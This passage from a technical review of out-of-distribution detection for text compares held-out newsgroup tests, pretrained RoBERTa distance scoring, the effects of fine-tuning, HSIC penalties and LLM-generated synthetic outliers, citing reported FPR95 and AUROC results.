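Tests that hold out some of the newsgroups avoid most of these problems, because inliers and outliers share their genre, length and preparation. When Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a simple classifier on 15 groups and used the other five as outliers, the softmax score had an AUROC of only 75%. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) uses a similar design, with the even-numbered groups as inliers and the odd-numbered ones as outliers. Wang and colleagues didn't test Conditional-i this way, so its text results don't measure how well it detects near outliers.

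### Pretrained language models

The GRU was already old-fashioned in 2022. By then, most text classifiers started from a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text. A transformer is a network that relates all the words of a text to each other. Pretrained transformers solve the usual 20 Newsgroups task without being trained on outliers, or even on the newsgroup posts.

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, without changing its weights. They scored each text by the distance from its feature to the inliers' features. They treated inliers as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted. With newsgroup posts as inliers, FPR95 was 0% on six of seven outlier sets, including Multi30K, and between 1.2% and 1.9% on the seventh, IMDB, depending on the distance used.

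Fine-tuning the network to classify the posts made detection worse. With the Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 on Multi30K rose from 0% to 17.5%. Uppaal and colleagues explain that the pretrained network puts each kind of text in its own cluster, but fine-tuning splits the inlier cluster into one cluster per class, and outliers end up in the spaces between them. Classifying posts by newsgroup with the pretrained features gives only 5.3% accuracy, about the same as guessing, so a practical system would need a second, fine-tuned copy of the network for classification.

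The result reverses when inliers and outliers come from the same source. Uppaal and colleagues split a collection of news articles into two sets of topics and used one set as outliers. The table gives results for the distance to the nearest inliers.

| Network | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 84.5% | 81.6% |
| Fine-tuned with cross-entropy | 46.5% | 92.5% |

This task leaves room for improvement and matches the class-based definition that HOOD and Conditional-i use. A penalty that helps only with Wikipedia sentences and restaurant reviews would not improve on an unchanged copy of RoBERTa.

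Nobody seems to have published a test of an HSIC penalty between inlier and outlier features in a transformer or a large language model. The closest recent use of HSIC is in *HIDE and Seek* (2025), which applies it with a Gaussian kernel to a language model's internal representations to detect hallucinations (false statements the model makes up). A language model computes a feature for every word or part of a word, so one text can supply many features. This removes the obstacle that kept HOOD and Conditional-i from using HSIC at test time, but the features would still need to be paired in a meaningful way.

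Large language models may also solve the problem of supplying training outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) use one to write them. They tested this on nine pairs of inlier and outlier datasets, for tasks such as detecting toxic comments and classifying sentiment, and report much lower false positive rates than earlier methods, down to zero in some cases. Unlike EDA, a language model can produce text on a new topic in the style of the inliers, which is the kind of outlier needed for a test on held-out newsgroups.

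Work on a related problem suggests that a penalty on a transformer's features could do harm that the usual tests miss. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) tries to remove the link between how typical a text is and the output of AI-text detectors, which tend to flag formal human writing by mistake. One penalty on the ELECTRA transformer barely changed AUROC on familiar data (from 0.999 to 0.995), but performance on text from unfamiliar AI generators fell from 0.94 to 0.36. The penalty had removed the cue that carried over to new generators. HSIC penalties target a different relationship, but tests of them on transformers should also include outliers that differ from the training outliers in genre and source.
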